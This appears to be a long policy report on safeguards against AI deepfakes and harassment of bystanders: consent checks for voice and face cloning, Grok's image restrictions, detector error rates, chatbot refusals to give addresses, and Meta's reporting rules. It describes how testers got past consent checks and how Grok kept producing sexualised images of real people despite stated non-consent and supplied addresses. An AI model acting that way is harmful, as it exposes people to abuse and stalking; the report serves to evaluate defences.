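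ElevenLabs checks its "professional" voice clones more strictly than its cheaper "instant" ones. Fora Soft, a software company, wrote in November 2026 that customers can make a professional clone only of their own voice. ElevenLabs' *What can I do if I failed to verify my Professional Voice* explains that a new microphone recording must sound like the uploaded audio. Anyone who runs out of attempts must wait 24 hours or ask the support team to look into it.

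### What became of Sora's likeness feature

The best-known live face check belonged to Sora, OpenAI's video app. TIME (2025) describes how the feature, then called "cameos", scanned a user's face, confirmed that the user was a live person, and recorded consent for friends to use the likeness. When the app launched in September 2025, OpenAI said it blocked videos of real people who had not opted in this way. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), the owner of a likeness decided who could use it and could withdraw permission at any time. The owner could also see every video that included it, even other users' drafts.

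OpenAI later renamed the feature "characters", and in March 2026 it made it much easier for users to depict family and friends by letting them upload a photograph and tick a box. A target's brother no longer had to scan his own face before somebody could put him in a video. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) says the company applied stricter content filters to these photographs than to characters, and stricter ones still to pictures of children.

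The new rule lasted about five weeks, from when OpenAI published it on 23 March until the Sora app and website closed on 26 April. On 24 March, Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the company was closing Sora to narrow its focus and save computing power. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the closing date for the version that outside developers used. The reported reasons don't concern likenesses, so the closure is not evidence that the consent feature failed.

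### Gate or register

Some services refuse to depict any real person's face or voice until that person has agreed, so people who never signed up are protected by default. Sora worked this way at launch, at least for living people. Other services, such as YouTube's likeness detection, protect only the people who have enrolled, and users may depict everyone else.

A consent check can work without identifying anyone. The software only has to detect a real face and find that no permission goes with it. The check therefore covers a target's mother, a target's colleague, and a stranger the attacker has mistaken for the target, none of whom would have thought to enrol.

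It also produces fewer false matches than a large register, because it can compare the face with only the few people who have given that user permission. But its mistakes are more likely to affect relatives. If a woman once let her ex-husband use her likeness, her sister is more likely than a stranger to be mistaken for her, and an identical twin almost certainly would be.

How much a consent requirement protects people also depends on how the service checks for consent. A service that uses a tick-box technically requires consent for every upload, but the uploader can tick the box without involving the person whose consent is required.

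### Three people in one photograph

Suppose a man uploads a photograph of his target, her brother and her young daughter. He asks for a video that would frighten the family but is not sexual, so the ban on sexual images of children does not apply. He has verified his own face and identity, but the three people in the photograph have never signed up.

| Procedure | Target | Her brother | Her small daughter |
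|---|---|---|---|
| Tick-box | Service accepts her face if he declares consent | Same | Same, though stricter content filters may apply |
| Spoken statement matched to a voice | No protection for her face; service refuses to clone her voice | Same | Same, unless somebody gets her to read the sentence |
| Live face recording, used as a gate | Service refuses | Service refuses | Service refuses |
| Live face recording, used as a register | Service accepts | Service accepts | Service accepts, unless a separate rule protects children |

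The voice check does not apply to the photograph. It matters only if the man also tries to clone the three people's voices, and then his own voice will not match theirs. The check protects the daughter less than the adults, because a small child may repeat the consent sentence for someone she trusts. Software can confirm that the voice is hers, but not that she understood what she agreed to.

The man's own verification does little to protect any of them, because it shows only that he agrees to the use of his own face. It may still deter him, since the company knows who he is, and it could help the police afterwards.

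If the target enrols her face after the first video, a register should block photographs of her but would still accept one that showed only her brother or daughter. Protecting the target alone could therefore give the attacker a reason to use her relatives instead, though no study cited here has looked for this. A gate avoids the problem if it requires permission for every face in the picture. If it requires permission for only one, a picture of the target with her brother and daughter would be accepted on her permission alone.

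### How the checks performed in tests

The main independent test covers voice cloning. In March 2025, Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* assessed Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify, and found that four failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. The researchers easily cloned voices with those four using publicly available audio, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025).

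The results by service, which NBC Miami reported, show how much the procedure matters:

- ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo required only a tick-box.
- Resemble AI required a recording made in real time, but the testers easily got past this.
- Descript required a specific spoken consent statement, and this was the only check that worked reasonably well.

Six services are too few to estimate how many across the market have weak checks, but they suggest that a live recording adds little unless the speaker must also read a set statement. The newer xAI and OpenAI procedures combine a set statement with voice matching, so they should probably do at least as well as Descript's. Nobody seems to have published an independent test of either.

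A later test, in Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), covered only Speechify. Law students at UCLA, who prepared the complaint in July, found that the service now asked the speaker to read a script and then asked the user to tick a box. The software did not check whether the speaker had read the script, so this apparent check of spoken consent protected people no better than the tick-box alone. The students tried to clone the voices of one public figure and one private individual, and the service stopped neither attempt. They also got cloned and ready-made voices to read scripts from known scams, including one in which a grandchild claims to be under arrest and begs for bail money.

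The Federation wants regulators to act against Speechify, so it had reason to present the product unfavourably. But whether the software checks a script is a matter of fact, and the company could easily prove it if the students were wrong. The Federation also says in its complaint that opening an account took only an email address, which would make a harasser harder to trace.

There is less evidence about face checks. Reality Defender, a deepfake-detection company, told TIME that it had got past Sora's face check within 24 hours. The company has a commercial interest in such results, but its claim is a reason not to assume that a live face recording is secure.

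Even a reliable check covers only the service that uses it. A harasser can go to a laxer competitor or an open-weight model. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025) proposes a "voice consent gate" and provides example code, which makes it easier for small developers to include a check, but they would still have to choose to do so.

### Why the wording of a request is not enough

A service that skips verification cannot reliably infer consent from how the user phrases a request. In the 1,526 confirmed Grok conversations, users presented themselves as the person depicted in 57 and referred to somebody else in the other 1,469.

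Fontana and colleagues think most of the 1,469 conversations were probably non-consensual, but they do not treat a user's wording as proof, since someone who writes "her" may have her permission and someone who writes "me" may be lying. A rule against editing other people would have covered 96% of these conversations as users phrased them. That percentage would probably fall under such a rule, because these users had no reason to hide whose picture it was.

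X can see whether the photograph came from the requester's own account or from somebody else's post, which is better evidence than the wording of the request. If it came from somebody else's post, X would have a good reason to refuse a revealing edit. A photograph from the requester's own account is a weaker reason to allow one, since people often post pictures of their friends and relatives.

### Consent under pressure

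xAI describes its passphrase check as "verifying your consent and presence". It can do the second much better than the first. If a woman's partner stands beside her and tells her to read the sentence, the words will be right and the voice will be hers. The check may even harm her later, because if she complains, the company has a recording in which she agrees.

None of the tests above covered this kind of pressure, and a software test probably could not. It matters because current and former partners are among the people most likely to stalk someone, and they have the access needed to apply it. A partner can also obtain consent honestly and misuse it after the relationship ends.

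The best protection is probably an easy way to withdraw consent. Sora's likeness controls let a woman who had left her partner revoke his access and find and delete the videos he had made, including his drafts. This would not remove copies he had already downloaded, and it would fail if he still had her phone or password. A service could go further by making permission expire after some months, or by asking her to reconfirm it later through an account that only she uses. Honest users would find these steps annoying, but the inconvenience seems small for a voice clone that might last for years.

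Consent can also be freely given but too broad. In *Sora might have a ’pervert’ problem on its hands*, Willison describes a journalist who let anyone on Sora use her likeness. A stranger made a video in which she appeared pregnant, and his profile consisted entirely of similar videos of women. Willison doubts that any filter could recognise every fetish. By March 2026 Sora offered a stricter setting that limited major changes to a person's appearance and kept them out of embarrassing situations. Such settings help people who have signed up, but most of a target's relatives have not.

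### Consent on behalf of a child or a dead relative

Someone else has to consent for a small child, and sometimes that person is the abuser. Even when neither parent is abusive, a service would need to know who has authority to consent. An uncle may have hundreds of pictures of his niece without any right to agree for her, and separated parents may disagree. Sora left this to the uploader, who ticked a box, and relied on stricter filters instead of checking. For images that frighten or humiliate without being sexual, the safest default is to refuse to depict any real child, although this also blocks a mother who wants to animate a birthday photograph.

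Strict voice checks block the cloning of most dead people's voices, because the dead cannot read the required sentence aloud. This protects a bereaved family from a cloned voice without requiring any of them to enrol, but it also prevents a widow from recreating her husband's voice for herself. The same rule limits one use that xAI advertises, restoring the voices of people who have lost the ability to speak, because they would have to create the clone while they could still read the sentence.

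Sora treated the famous dead differently. Users could depict historical figures without anyone's permission, and some made degrading videos of Martin Luther King Jr. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI paused the use of King's likeness after his daughter objected, and that it would accept requests from estates and authorised representatives. In effect, OpenAI kept a list of dead people whom users could not depict. *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma*, a law journal article, notes that other historical figures remained available and that OpenAI cited "strong free speech interests" in depicting them.

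Another law review article, *Forgiveness Before Permission*, criticises Sora for acting first and seeking approval afterwards. That approach is hardest on families with no public profile. King's estate has representatives who know how to complain, but an ordinary family may not know that a video exists. Relatives also don't always agree. If a stalker is the widower of his target's sister, a rule that lets the next of kin decide could give him control of the sister's likeness.

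### Lawful uses that a gate would block

A strict consent check also stops people who mean no harm. A politician is unlikely to approve a satirical video of himself, and a broadcaster may have good reason to reconstruct an event whose participants refuse to cooperate. The Sora tick-box had a smaller version of this problem, since a user who wanted to animate a photograph of a late grandfather could not truthfully declare that everyone in it had consented.

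Consent verification is especially difficult for group photographs. Suppose a couple want to repair a scratched wedding picture with 12 guests in it, and each guest independently has a 90% chance of completing a consent check. The chance that all 12 complete it is only about 28%, and it falls to zero if one guest has died or nobody remembers who he was.

These drawbacks are a good reason not to require consent for every edit, but a much weaker reason to drop the requirement altogether. A service could repair scratches and faded colours without consent, but require it before making somebody move, speak or change clothes. The case for a strict requirement is strongest for voice cloning, because people often have innocent reasons to edit a photograph of others but seldom need to generate new speech in a private individual's voice.

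### Harassment that involves no copied face or voice

Consent checks apply only when someone copies a likeness, so they don't cover a threatening text or a chatbot's answer that lists a woman's address and her children's names. The Grok replies in Futurism's test would have passed every procedure described above. A picture in which software invents a masked stranger's hidden features would also pass, even if the result resembles a real person, because the user never supplied that person's photograph.

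Consent verification protects relatives and colleagues who receive fabricated material only indirectly. If a strict consent check had blocked the Ohio video of a woman with her father, her co-workers could not have received it. But it would not have stopped the real intimate pictures Strahler also sent, or his messages making demands of the women's mothers. In the South Florida stalking case, if the sender used a generator, a consent check could have covered only the mother's agreement to the altered images, not the daughter who allegedly received them.

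## Can a safeguard work without knowing who the person is?

An act-based rule forbids a kind of output regardless of who appears in it. For example, a ban on using AI to undress real people in images protects a target's mother even if no company has heard of her and she has never enrolled for protection. A company can also examine a whole conversation, the purpose of a request or the history of an account without identifying the person whose face or address is involved.

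| Safeguard | Bystanders it could protect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on sexualising any real person | Depicted people, including anyone depicted by mistake; recipients, because there is nothing to send them | Threats, addresses and non-sexual humiliation |
| Check on the whole conversation and its images | The same people, and sometimes those under pressure | Anything outside that conversation |
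| Refusal to compile addresses and relatives | Located people, and strangers at a wrong address | Searches on data brokers' own sites |
| Detection of harassing purpose in text | People under pressure, and recipients | Messages that attackers write themselves |
| Limits on accounts that keep trying | All five roles, once the company has noticed the user | First offences and new accounts |

### Banning the act

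Software applying an act-based rule has to decide whether a picture shows a real person and whether the requested change would sexualise them. It can ignore the person's fame and age, so in a photograph of a target with her brother and daughter, all three get the same protection.

The hard part is defining a sexualising edit. Fontana and colleagues sorted their 1,526 confirmed Grok conversations into overlapping categories by what users asked for. Users asked for more revealing clothes in 60.4% of the conversations, and to remove clothing or show more skin in 42.2%. They also asked for a change of pose or camera angle in 20.2% and an exaggerated body part in 10.3%. A rule limited to nudity or particular garments would miss some of these requests, so it is better to judge how much more sexual the finished picture is than the original.

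Deciding whether a picture is intimate requires judgement. Three researchers who separately labelled 200 conversations agreed substantially but not completely, partly because they differed on this question. Standards of intimacy also vary between communities. A fabricated picture of a woman without her headscarf could do her serious harm, but most filters would probably let it through.

The same kind of rule could cover non-sexual abuse. A generator could refuse to show any real person injured, tied up or dead, which would stop a fake kidnapping photograph of a target's son. It would also stop some satire and film-making. One compromise is to apply the rule only to uploaded photographs. Satirists could still ask for a president by name, but a harasser would usually have to upload a photograph of a private individual.

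### What X's restrictions achieved

X's two restrictions on Grok are the best-documented test of an act-based rule. The first, a limit to paying subscribers, began on 9 January 2026. X announced the second, a block on revealing edits of real people, for all users on 14 January. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, also quotes a measure under which X would stop users from generating new images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only where such images are illegal.

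The rule left a gap for celebrities, because the model could draw them without a photograph. It could usually depict a private individual only by editing a photograph, and X said it had blocked such edits everywhere. On paper, the rule therefore protected private individuals, such as a target's mother, slightly better than celebrities.

The subscription requirement had a wider gap, because a company can offer the same model through several websites and apps. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites reporting that people without a subscription could still make images through Grok's own website and mobile app.

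Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reports that nine reporters tested Grok after the new curbs and found that it still made sexualised images of people, even when told that the subjects did not consent. It complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) later that month, according to Android Headlines' *grok ai produces sexualized images in recent tests despite new restrictions*. With so few requests, the drop could easily be chance. Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Meta's Llama declined the same or nearly identical requests, so a company can enforce such a rule much better than xAI did.

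The reporters were probing for weaknesses, so their figures do not measure how often ordinary users obtained such images. The same investigation, carried in the Irish Examiner as *Grok still produces sexualized images*, found that Grok's public account was no longer producing "the same flood" of them.

Fontana and colleagues collected their whole sample after both restrictions had begun and still found 2.94% to 3.05% of image conversations abusive, so the restrictions did not end the abuse. Cases appeared throughout the five weeks, and on one day the share rose slightly above 6%. Without an earlier sample, nobody can tell from these data whether the restrictions reduced the abuse.

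The percentage would be hard to interpret even with an earlier sample, because the data include only conversations in which Grok produced an image, not refusals. If users make 9,700 acceptable requests and 300 abusive ones, and Grok fulfils them all, 3% of the images are abusive. If they instead make 3,000 abusive requests and Grok refuses 2,700 of them, the share is still 3%, even though the safeguard has blocked 90% of the abusive requests. X could settle the question by publishing data on Grok's refusals. It had already declined a request for Grok data that the researchers made in late 2025 under an EU law on platform transparency.

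Later reports suggest that the problem continued. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that a WIRED investigation still found explicit material on Grok in June. A Ukrainian summary of the same investigation, InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), adds that Canada's privacy commissioner had not yet seen evidence that the new limits worked.

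The attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued over the images in November (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*). They allege that Grok had a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity (Scripps News, 2026, *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*). If that is right, xAI was trying to block sexual images of real people in a product designed to make sexual images, which is harder than blocking all sexual images.

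### Checking the whole conversation

Many abusive edits look harmless when each message is checked alone. A user may ask for several small changes, or attach a second picture that shows the intended result, so that no single message mentions anything sexual. Fontana and colleagues therefore recommend checking the conversation, every attached image and the finished picture together before publication. Software could also compare the latest version with the first photograph to assess the combined effect of the edits.

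Context can also reveal a user's purpose. If a user complains at length about his ex-wife and then uploads a photograph of her sister, his complaints give the service a reason for caution. They also suggest that the woman in the photograph is probably a bystander, even if the service does not have her name.

The disadvantage is that the service has to analyse more of what its users write, including the great majority who have done nothing wrong.

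### The price of false alarms

Fontana and colleagues' detector examined the user's words, the original picture and the result together, so its results give an idea of how often such a check would be wrong. It flagged 2,643 of 50,041 conversations, and a researcher confirmed 1,526 of those as abusive. If X had blocked every flagged image, it would also have blocked the other 1,117, about 2.3% of the 48,515 conversations not confirmed as abusive. It would have blocked roughly three acceptable images for every four abusive ones.

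The real effect on legitimate users could be larger or smaller. Some of the 1,117 were probably borderline, because the researchers found it hard to tell whether certain pictures were intimate or showed a real person. But 57 of the confirmed conversations came from users who said they were the person in the picture, and blocking those may have stopped adults from editing images of themselves.

The detector also missed about 2% of the abusive conversations in the researchers' test sample of 200. It had already flagged half of that sample, so it probably misses a larger share in ordinary use. If one in every 100 unflagged conversations were abusive, that would add about 470 cases to the 1,526.

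Blocking every flagged image is clearly worthwhile for the people in the pictures, who suffer harm when the filter misses an image and gain nothing from the edits the service allows. For most users, a 2.3% chance of refusal is a minor annoyance, but someone who sells swimwear, performs in adult films or makes art with nudes could trigger the filter repeatedly.

A service could ease that burden by responding to a flag with another check. A user who says that a picture shows her could prove it with a live face recording, which only about 5% of conversations would require. The other option is human review. At the same flag rate, the 4.6 million images that Grok made in the 11 days around New Year would have required about 22,000 reviews a day, and the reviewers would have had to look at many victims' pictures.

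The balance also depends on how common abuse is. If abuse were a tenth as common, the same detector would block more than seven acceptable images for every abusive one. Automatic blocking seems justified on X, where a refused edit is a minor inconvenience to the user and a published one appears in front of the victim's friends. On a service with much less abuse, an extra check would be fairer than automatic blocking.

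### Refusing to locate people

An attacker who only wants to find a bystander may never use an image of them, so chatbots need a separate rule about addresses. If the rule covers only private individuals, the chatbot has to work out who is private, which brings back the problem with public-figure lists. A rule against giving out anyone's home address avoids this and still lets a senator's constituents get her office address. A rule about naming relatives is harder to write, because an encyclopaedia may name a president's children. A workable rule might let chatbots state family ties that are already widely published, but not add addresses, phone numbers, schools or workplaces.

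In January 2026 Sherman asked Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI for "someone's home address", and all four refused. This was an easy test because the request named nobody, so there was no address to find. When Futurism tested chatbots with real names, only Grok complied.

Sherman then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else to look. Both listed types of public records and people-search services, and both warned against stalking. Gemini named particular services straight away, and ChatGPT named ten when Sherman asked for them. ChatGPT also offered to help write a polite message asking the person for their address, which would help an old friend but be of little use to a stalker.

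A refusal only removes a shortcut for a determined attacker, who can still go to the data brokers. It may do more for strangers who share a target's name, because it stops the chatbot from giving out their addresses by mistake. Sherman puts most of the blame on the brokers but argues that AI companies help them by lobbying for the freedom to collect public records.

Developers also run their own tests. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes updated multi-message tests on tracking and surveillance, and rates the model's overall performance on safeguards as comparable to Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Longer conversations are a realistic test, since Sherman needed only a second question to get directions. But outsiders cannot learn from a comparison of two of a company's own models how often either would help someone find a target's parents. For a better independent audit, researchers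 would recruit consenting families, then ask each chatbot for one member's relatives and their addresses.

### Recognising harassment in text

Chatbots can also write threats, false accusations and messages made to look as if a friend sent them. A service could look for signs of harassment, such as a demand combined with a threat, or a user's remark that the recipient has asked him to stop. This would protect people under pressure, such as the mothers in the Ohio case.

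Purpose is harder to detect than subject matter. Medeiros and colleagues tested their labelling software on 200 forum posts, using a score out of 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. The software scored 0.92 at recognising mentions of tools and other resources, for which keywords were enough, but 0.68 at identifying what the poster was doing, such as asking for or offering help. Newer models may well do better, and chatbot requests differ from forum posts.

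A better model would not remove all of the difficulty. A woman who pastes her stalker's messages into a chatbot to prepare a police report supplies the same threats, names and addresses that he did. A filter that reacted to those words would refuse to help her. Judging what the user wants written is safer, because a chatbot can then summarise a threat for the police and still refuse to write one addressed to somebody's mother.

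Even a perfect detector would have only a modest effect, because writing a frightening message takes no special skill. Nobody seems to have measured how often harassers use chatbots for this.

### Limiting accounts that keep trying

A company can also act against the user. The confirmed Grok cases came from 839 accounts, about 4% of the accounts in the sample that asked for an image. Of these, 170 produced more than one case each and together accounted for 857 cases, or 56.2% of the total. The nine most active accounts produced 309 cases, or 20.3%.

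These percentages overstate what a limit could prevent, because they include each account's first offence:

| If X had suspended | Cases prevented | Share of 1,526 |
|---|---|---|
| Every account after its first case | 687 | 45% |
| Every account after its second case | 517 | 34% |
| Only the nine most active, after their first case | 300 | 20% |

The estimates assume that X would notice every case immediately and that nobody would return with a new account. But many accounts that appeared only once may have been used for abuse more than once. A company can also count refused attempts, which the researchers could not see. A limit on those attempts could stop a persistent user before they produce a first abusive image.

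False alarms matter more when a company may close an account than when it blocks a single image. The researcher did not confirm about 42% of the detector's flags, and a swimwear seller could get several flags in a week. A person should therefore review the images before the company closes an account. Temporarily suspending image editing would be a milder first step.

Account limits work best against people who abuse many strangers. A man who makes a single fake of his ex-wife's father may never reach the limit. Fontana and colleagues recommend ways to identify repeated targeting of the same person. Software could check whether an account keeps uploading the same face without identifying the person, though it would still have to process biometric data.

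A company can also go to court, but no company could sue 839 people every five weeks. In July 2026 xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*).

A few people also posted much of the material on the anonymous request board that Cui and colleagues studied. Sixty-one named users posted 20.7% of the synthetic intimate images and videos, and the most active posted 780. Requests rose when that user opened new threads, so removing a few suppliers might also reduce demand. But most of the board's posts were anonymous, and suppliers who ran a model on their own computers had no account that an AI company could close.

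### Open-weight models and the services around them

All the safeguards above depend on a company that runs the model and can see the request, so they do not work on open-weight models that people run on their own computers. Cui and colleagues estimate that two families of such models made about 58% of the fully synthetic still images on the board, and that two other families made about 74% of the videos. The makers of the leading video model say they removed inappropriate content from its training data, but users can restore the missing ability with further training.

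Other companies, including the sites that host models, still have some influence. Civitai, one of the largest hosts, banned models of real people in spring 2025. Ding and colleagues cite a report that users then copied more than 5,000 models to Hugging Face, another host. Cui and colleagues found that nearly all the explicit models shared on the request board came from a single archive. Of the models shared through that archive, 63% had been deleted from their original host at least once but could still be downloaded. Deleting models after release therefore achieves little, and hosts would do better to check them before publishing them.

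Medeiros and colleagues saw a brief rise in posts about such resources on another board two months after Civitai's ban. Users may have moved there because of the ban, but the timing alone does not prove that.

Bans on models of real people also help celebrities more than private individuals. Of the 1,451 explicit models that Cui and colleagues collected, 864 imitated a particular person, and almost all of those people were famous women. An attacker does not need a model of a target's mother, because a general model for sexual edits is enough. To protect her, a host would have to apply an act-based rule to the models themselves and reject any designed to sexualise real people. Some general models are useful for lawful adult fiction, so the host would have to judge each one by its description and likely use.

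App stores have more power over the commercial apps that people without technical skill tend to use. According to Ding and colleagues, the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in photographs. People had downloaded them more than 705 million times, though many may have wanted them for something else. Both companies removed dozens of the apps after press coverage. Apple also threatened to remove Grok from its store, so a store can put pressure on the maker of a general-purpose chatbot.

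Payment firms could refuse to serve sellers of undressing tools, and search engines could stop directing people to the tools. In 2025, 47 US attorneys general asked both industries to do so. An audit that Ding and colleagues cite found links to these tools among the first 20 results on Google, Yahoo and Bing.

Money also affects how these services spread. Many Reddit users advertised undressing apps in return for free credits. In October 2025 one app gave itself the right to cancel these rewards, and Medeiros and colleagues found that mentions of it then fell sharply. Some users switched to other apps, so a payment firm that cut off only one seller might send customers to another.

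Companies that provide web hosting and sign-in services may have the most leverage. In another audit that Ding and colleagues cite, Amazon and Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of 85 undressing websites, and 53 of the sites let users sign in through Google. MrDeepFakes, the celebrity-only site described earlier, had more than 650,000 users when it closed in May 2025. Its operators said a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn and they had lost data.

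Forums and file-sharing services could remove the guides that teach people to make synthetic intimate images. Medeiros and colleagues identified 71 named users who began posting such images during the study, and 40 of them had previously interacted with someone who taught others. People who already want to learn will look for a teacher, so this finding does not prove that removing the guides would have stopped those users.

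These companies don't have to identify the person in a picture, so a private individual benefits as much as a celebrity when an undressing app loses its host or its customers. This affects casual users most, because they need an app they can find and pay for. Someone who has already downloaded a free model and learned to use it can make an image of a target's relative without any of these services, and may need only a phone to send it.

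## Who can report the abuse, and who finds out about it?

Once a fabricated image is online, the people in it depend on a platform to take it down, and platforms often act only after a report. When a campaign spreads to a target's relatives, the person who has seen the image may not be the person whose report the platform will accept. In the Ohio case, co-workers received the fabricated video of a woman with her father, but the father may not have known about it.

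Some platforms have a self-report requirement, meaning they act only when the depicted person complains. A June 2026 decision about Instagram shows how this works for somebody with no public profile.

### A friend's report that did not count

In September 2025, an Instagram user posted an eight-second video of a woman adjusting a close-fitting dress, with her underwear visible in a few frames. Meta's software flagged the post the next day as potentially harmful and likely to spread, but nobody reviewed it. A few days later two users reported it as pornography, and nobody reviewed those reports either. One of the users, a friend of the woman, appealed to Meta without success and then to the Oversight Board. The friend said the video was AI-generated and was damaging the woman's reputation. The woman had already closed her account, but the user who posted the video continued to make sexualised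 content from her image.

Meta's specialists reviewed the video only after the Board raised the case. They left it up but restricted it to adults. Meta said it had no indication that the woman was "a real person", because she had not reported the video herself. It also said the video would have broken its rule on intimate images if she had reported it.

The age restriction did little for her because the people whose opinions matter most to someone's reputation, such as colleagues and relatives, are mostly adults. On 23 June 2026, about nine months after the video appeared, the Board overturned Meta's decision and required the company to remove it.

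### Whose report Meta accepts

Meta's rule on non-consensual intimate images has three conditions. The image must be non-commercial and come from a private setting, the person in it must be nude, nearly nude or in a sexual pose, and there must be a sign that they did not consent. That sign can be a vengeful caption or comment, or confirmation from the police, the media or an organisation Meta trusts. It can also be a report from the person depicted or from someone with the same name.

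Other Meta rules treat reports differently:

| Meta's rule | What it covers | Whose report can lead to removal |
|---|---|---|
| Non-consensual intimate images | Nude, nearly nude or sexual images from a private setting | The depicted person's, unless there is another accepted sign of non-consent |
| "Derogatory sexualized photoshop" | A real person's head on a nude or sexually posed body | Anyone's |
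| "Unwanted manipulated imagery" | Some altered images of private adults, which need not be sexual | Only the depicted person's |
| Impersonation | Accounts that pose as someone else | Anyone's |

The friend's report could have counted under Meta's "photoshop" rule, but the woman did not meet that rule's definition of near-nudity. She met only the broader definition in the rule that required her own report.

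The Board saw self-reporting as the only effective route for people who are not public figures, because they can rarely rely on the other accepted signs of non-consent. A police report, for example, requires a separate complaint that officers must decide to pursue. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* (2025), a multinational study, found that few victims go to the police and that their most common response is to confront the perpetrator. First-time victims are also unlikely to have an organisation that can speak for them.

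Non-sexual images have even less protection. In Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026), someone had altered a news interview with a young volunteer so that she appeared to claim an official health post and give dietary advice while eating junk food. Meta left the video up because its rule on manipulated images did not cover fabricated conduct. The Board overturned that decision in September 2026. Under Meta's original reading, a fake video of a target's brother confessing to theft would have stayed up even if he had complained.

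Children are partly exempt from having to report abuse themselves. Meta's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024), a case page last updated in June 2025, says parents can ask the company, on behalf of children under 13, to remove content that breaks its rules. Where a rule requires self-reporting, teenagers may have to report a humiliating picture themselves if it isn't sexual.

### What the Board proposed

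The Board made three new recommendations. Meta should:

- treat signs that an image is an AI-made sexualised impersonation of a real person as evidence that the person did not consent;
- let users name "connected accounts", such as those of friends or relatives, that can report intimate images on their behalf;
- add AI-made sexualised impersonation as a separate category in its reporting and appeal forms worldwide.

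Under the first proposal, a moderator would look at captions, comments and page titles for signs that the image imitates a real person. If there were none, and the user had disclosed that the image was AI-generated, Meta could conclude that the woman was invented. In 2024 the Board had recommended that Meta treat AI generation itself as a sign of non-consent. The Board still preferred that approach, but Meta had not adopted it.

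The separate category should help reports reach the right reviewers. Experts told the Board that general labels such as "nudity" and "harassment" produce inconsistent results. Meta had a special form for reporting intimate images, including deepfakes, but when the Board decided the case, only residents of Texas and Florida could use the form.

### Meta's objection to reports from other people

Meta argues that it cannot check at scale whether someone who claims to speak for the depicted person really does. If it accepted such reports anyway, anyone could falsely report images that adults had shared willingly. This concern is serious because a hostile ex-partner could use false reports to remove a performer's lawful work. *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization* suggests that platforms consider accepting reports from more people, but acknowledges that false reports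 might make this impractical.

Connected accounts partly address Meta's objection, because the depicted person would choose her representatives in advance. The Board also accepted that a broader view of non-consent might occasionally lead Meta to remove an image someone had made willingly, but thought the harm to victims was severe enough to justify the risk.

However, connected accounts probably would not have helped the woman in this case, because users would choose them in their account settings and she had closed her account. Her friend could have reported for her only if she had named the friend beforehand and Meta had kept the permission. Bystanders face the same problem, since a target's father is unlikely to appoint a representative before he knows that anyone might use his face. Some Board members therefore wanted Meta to consider accepting reports from any account holder who recognises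 the person depicted, if that person has no account or has not named the reporter as a representative.

These members have the better argument if a friend's report leads to a review instead of an automatic removal. Meta's objection is about how far it can trust such a report, which is a poor reason not to look at the video. A reviewer could check whether the account had posted other images of the same woman, or ask the friend to send her a link to confirm the complaint. A false report would then take up some staff time but would not on its own remove a lawful post. WITNESS, a human rights organisation, made a related proposal in the Oversight Board's public comments, asking Meta to stop closing such reports without human review.

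A US law may make false reports more dangerous. Since 19 May 2026, it has required platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, which must come from the depicted person or someone authorised to act for them. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher quoted in Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, says that the short deadline, large fines and immunity for good-faith mistakes encourage companies to remove whatever people report. She worries especially about trans people and about sex workers whose images are consensual. A friend's report should therefore start a review without automatically counting as a legal request.

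If a woman can connect another person's account to hers so that they can report abuse on her behalf, a controlling partner could insist that she name him. She would need to be able to remove him without his knowing and to see every report he made in her name.

### Meta's reply

Meta agreed to remove the video, as required, because the Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts are binding. The Board's three recommendations are not binding, and Meta's response, updated on 22 September 2026, lists all of them as "assessing feasibility".

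That label is too favorable for the first, because Meta writes in the same response that the proposed sign of non-consent is not "operationally feasible" for its intimate-image rule. Meta argues that people sometimes willingly share AI images of themselves, and that an age restriction may be more proportionate than removal. It says it will look for other ways to achieve the same aim.

The Board first suggested connected accounts in April 2025, for bullying reports. Meta said it would evaluate the idea and was still doing so 17 months later. It repeats its objection that it has no reliable way to verify a representative's authority. This objection seems weaker for connected accounts than for reports from strangers, because the user would grant permission while logged in. Meta would still have to guard against stolen accounts and coercion, but it already faces both problems when people report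 for themselves.

Meta also points to tools that spare victims from reporting each post, mainly hash matching.

### How hash matching works

StopNCII offers hash matching to adults, for both real and AI-generated images. NCMEC, the US child protection nonprofit, runs a similar service for images of people under 18. It is called Take It Down, like the US law, but the two are separate. Both services work in much the same way:

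1. The person selects the image on their own phone or computer.
2. Software on that device calculates the image's fingerprint, or hash. The service receives the hash but not the image.
3. Participating companies get the hash and compare it with the hashes of images on their platforms.
4. If two hashes are close enough, the company can check the image against its rules and remove it.

PDQ, a hashing method that Meta released in 2019, describes each picture with 256 ones and zeros. Shrinking or compressing a picture usually changes only a few of these digits, whereas two unrelated pictures differ in about half, or 128. A common rule is to treat two pictures as close enough to match if they differ in no more than 31 of these digits.

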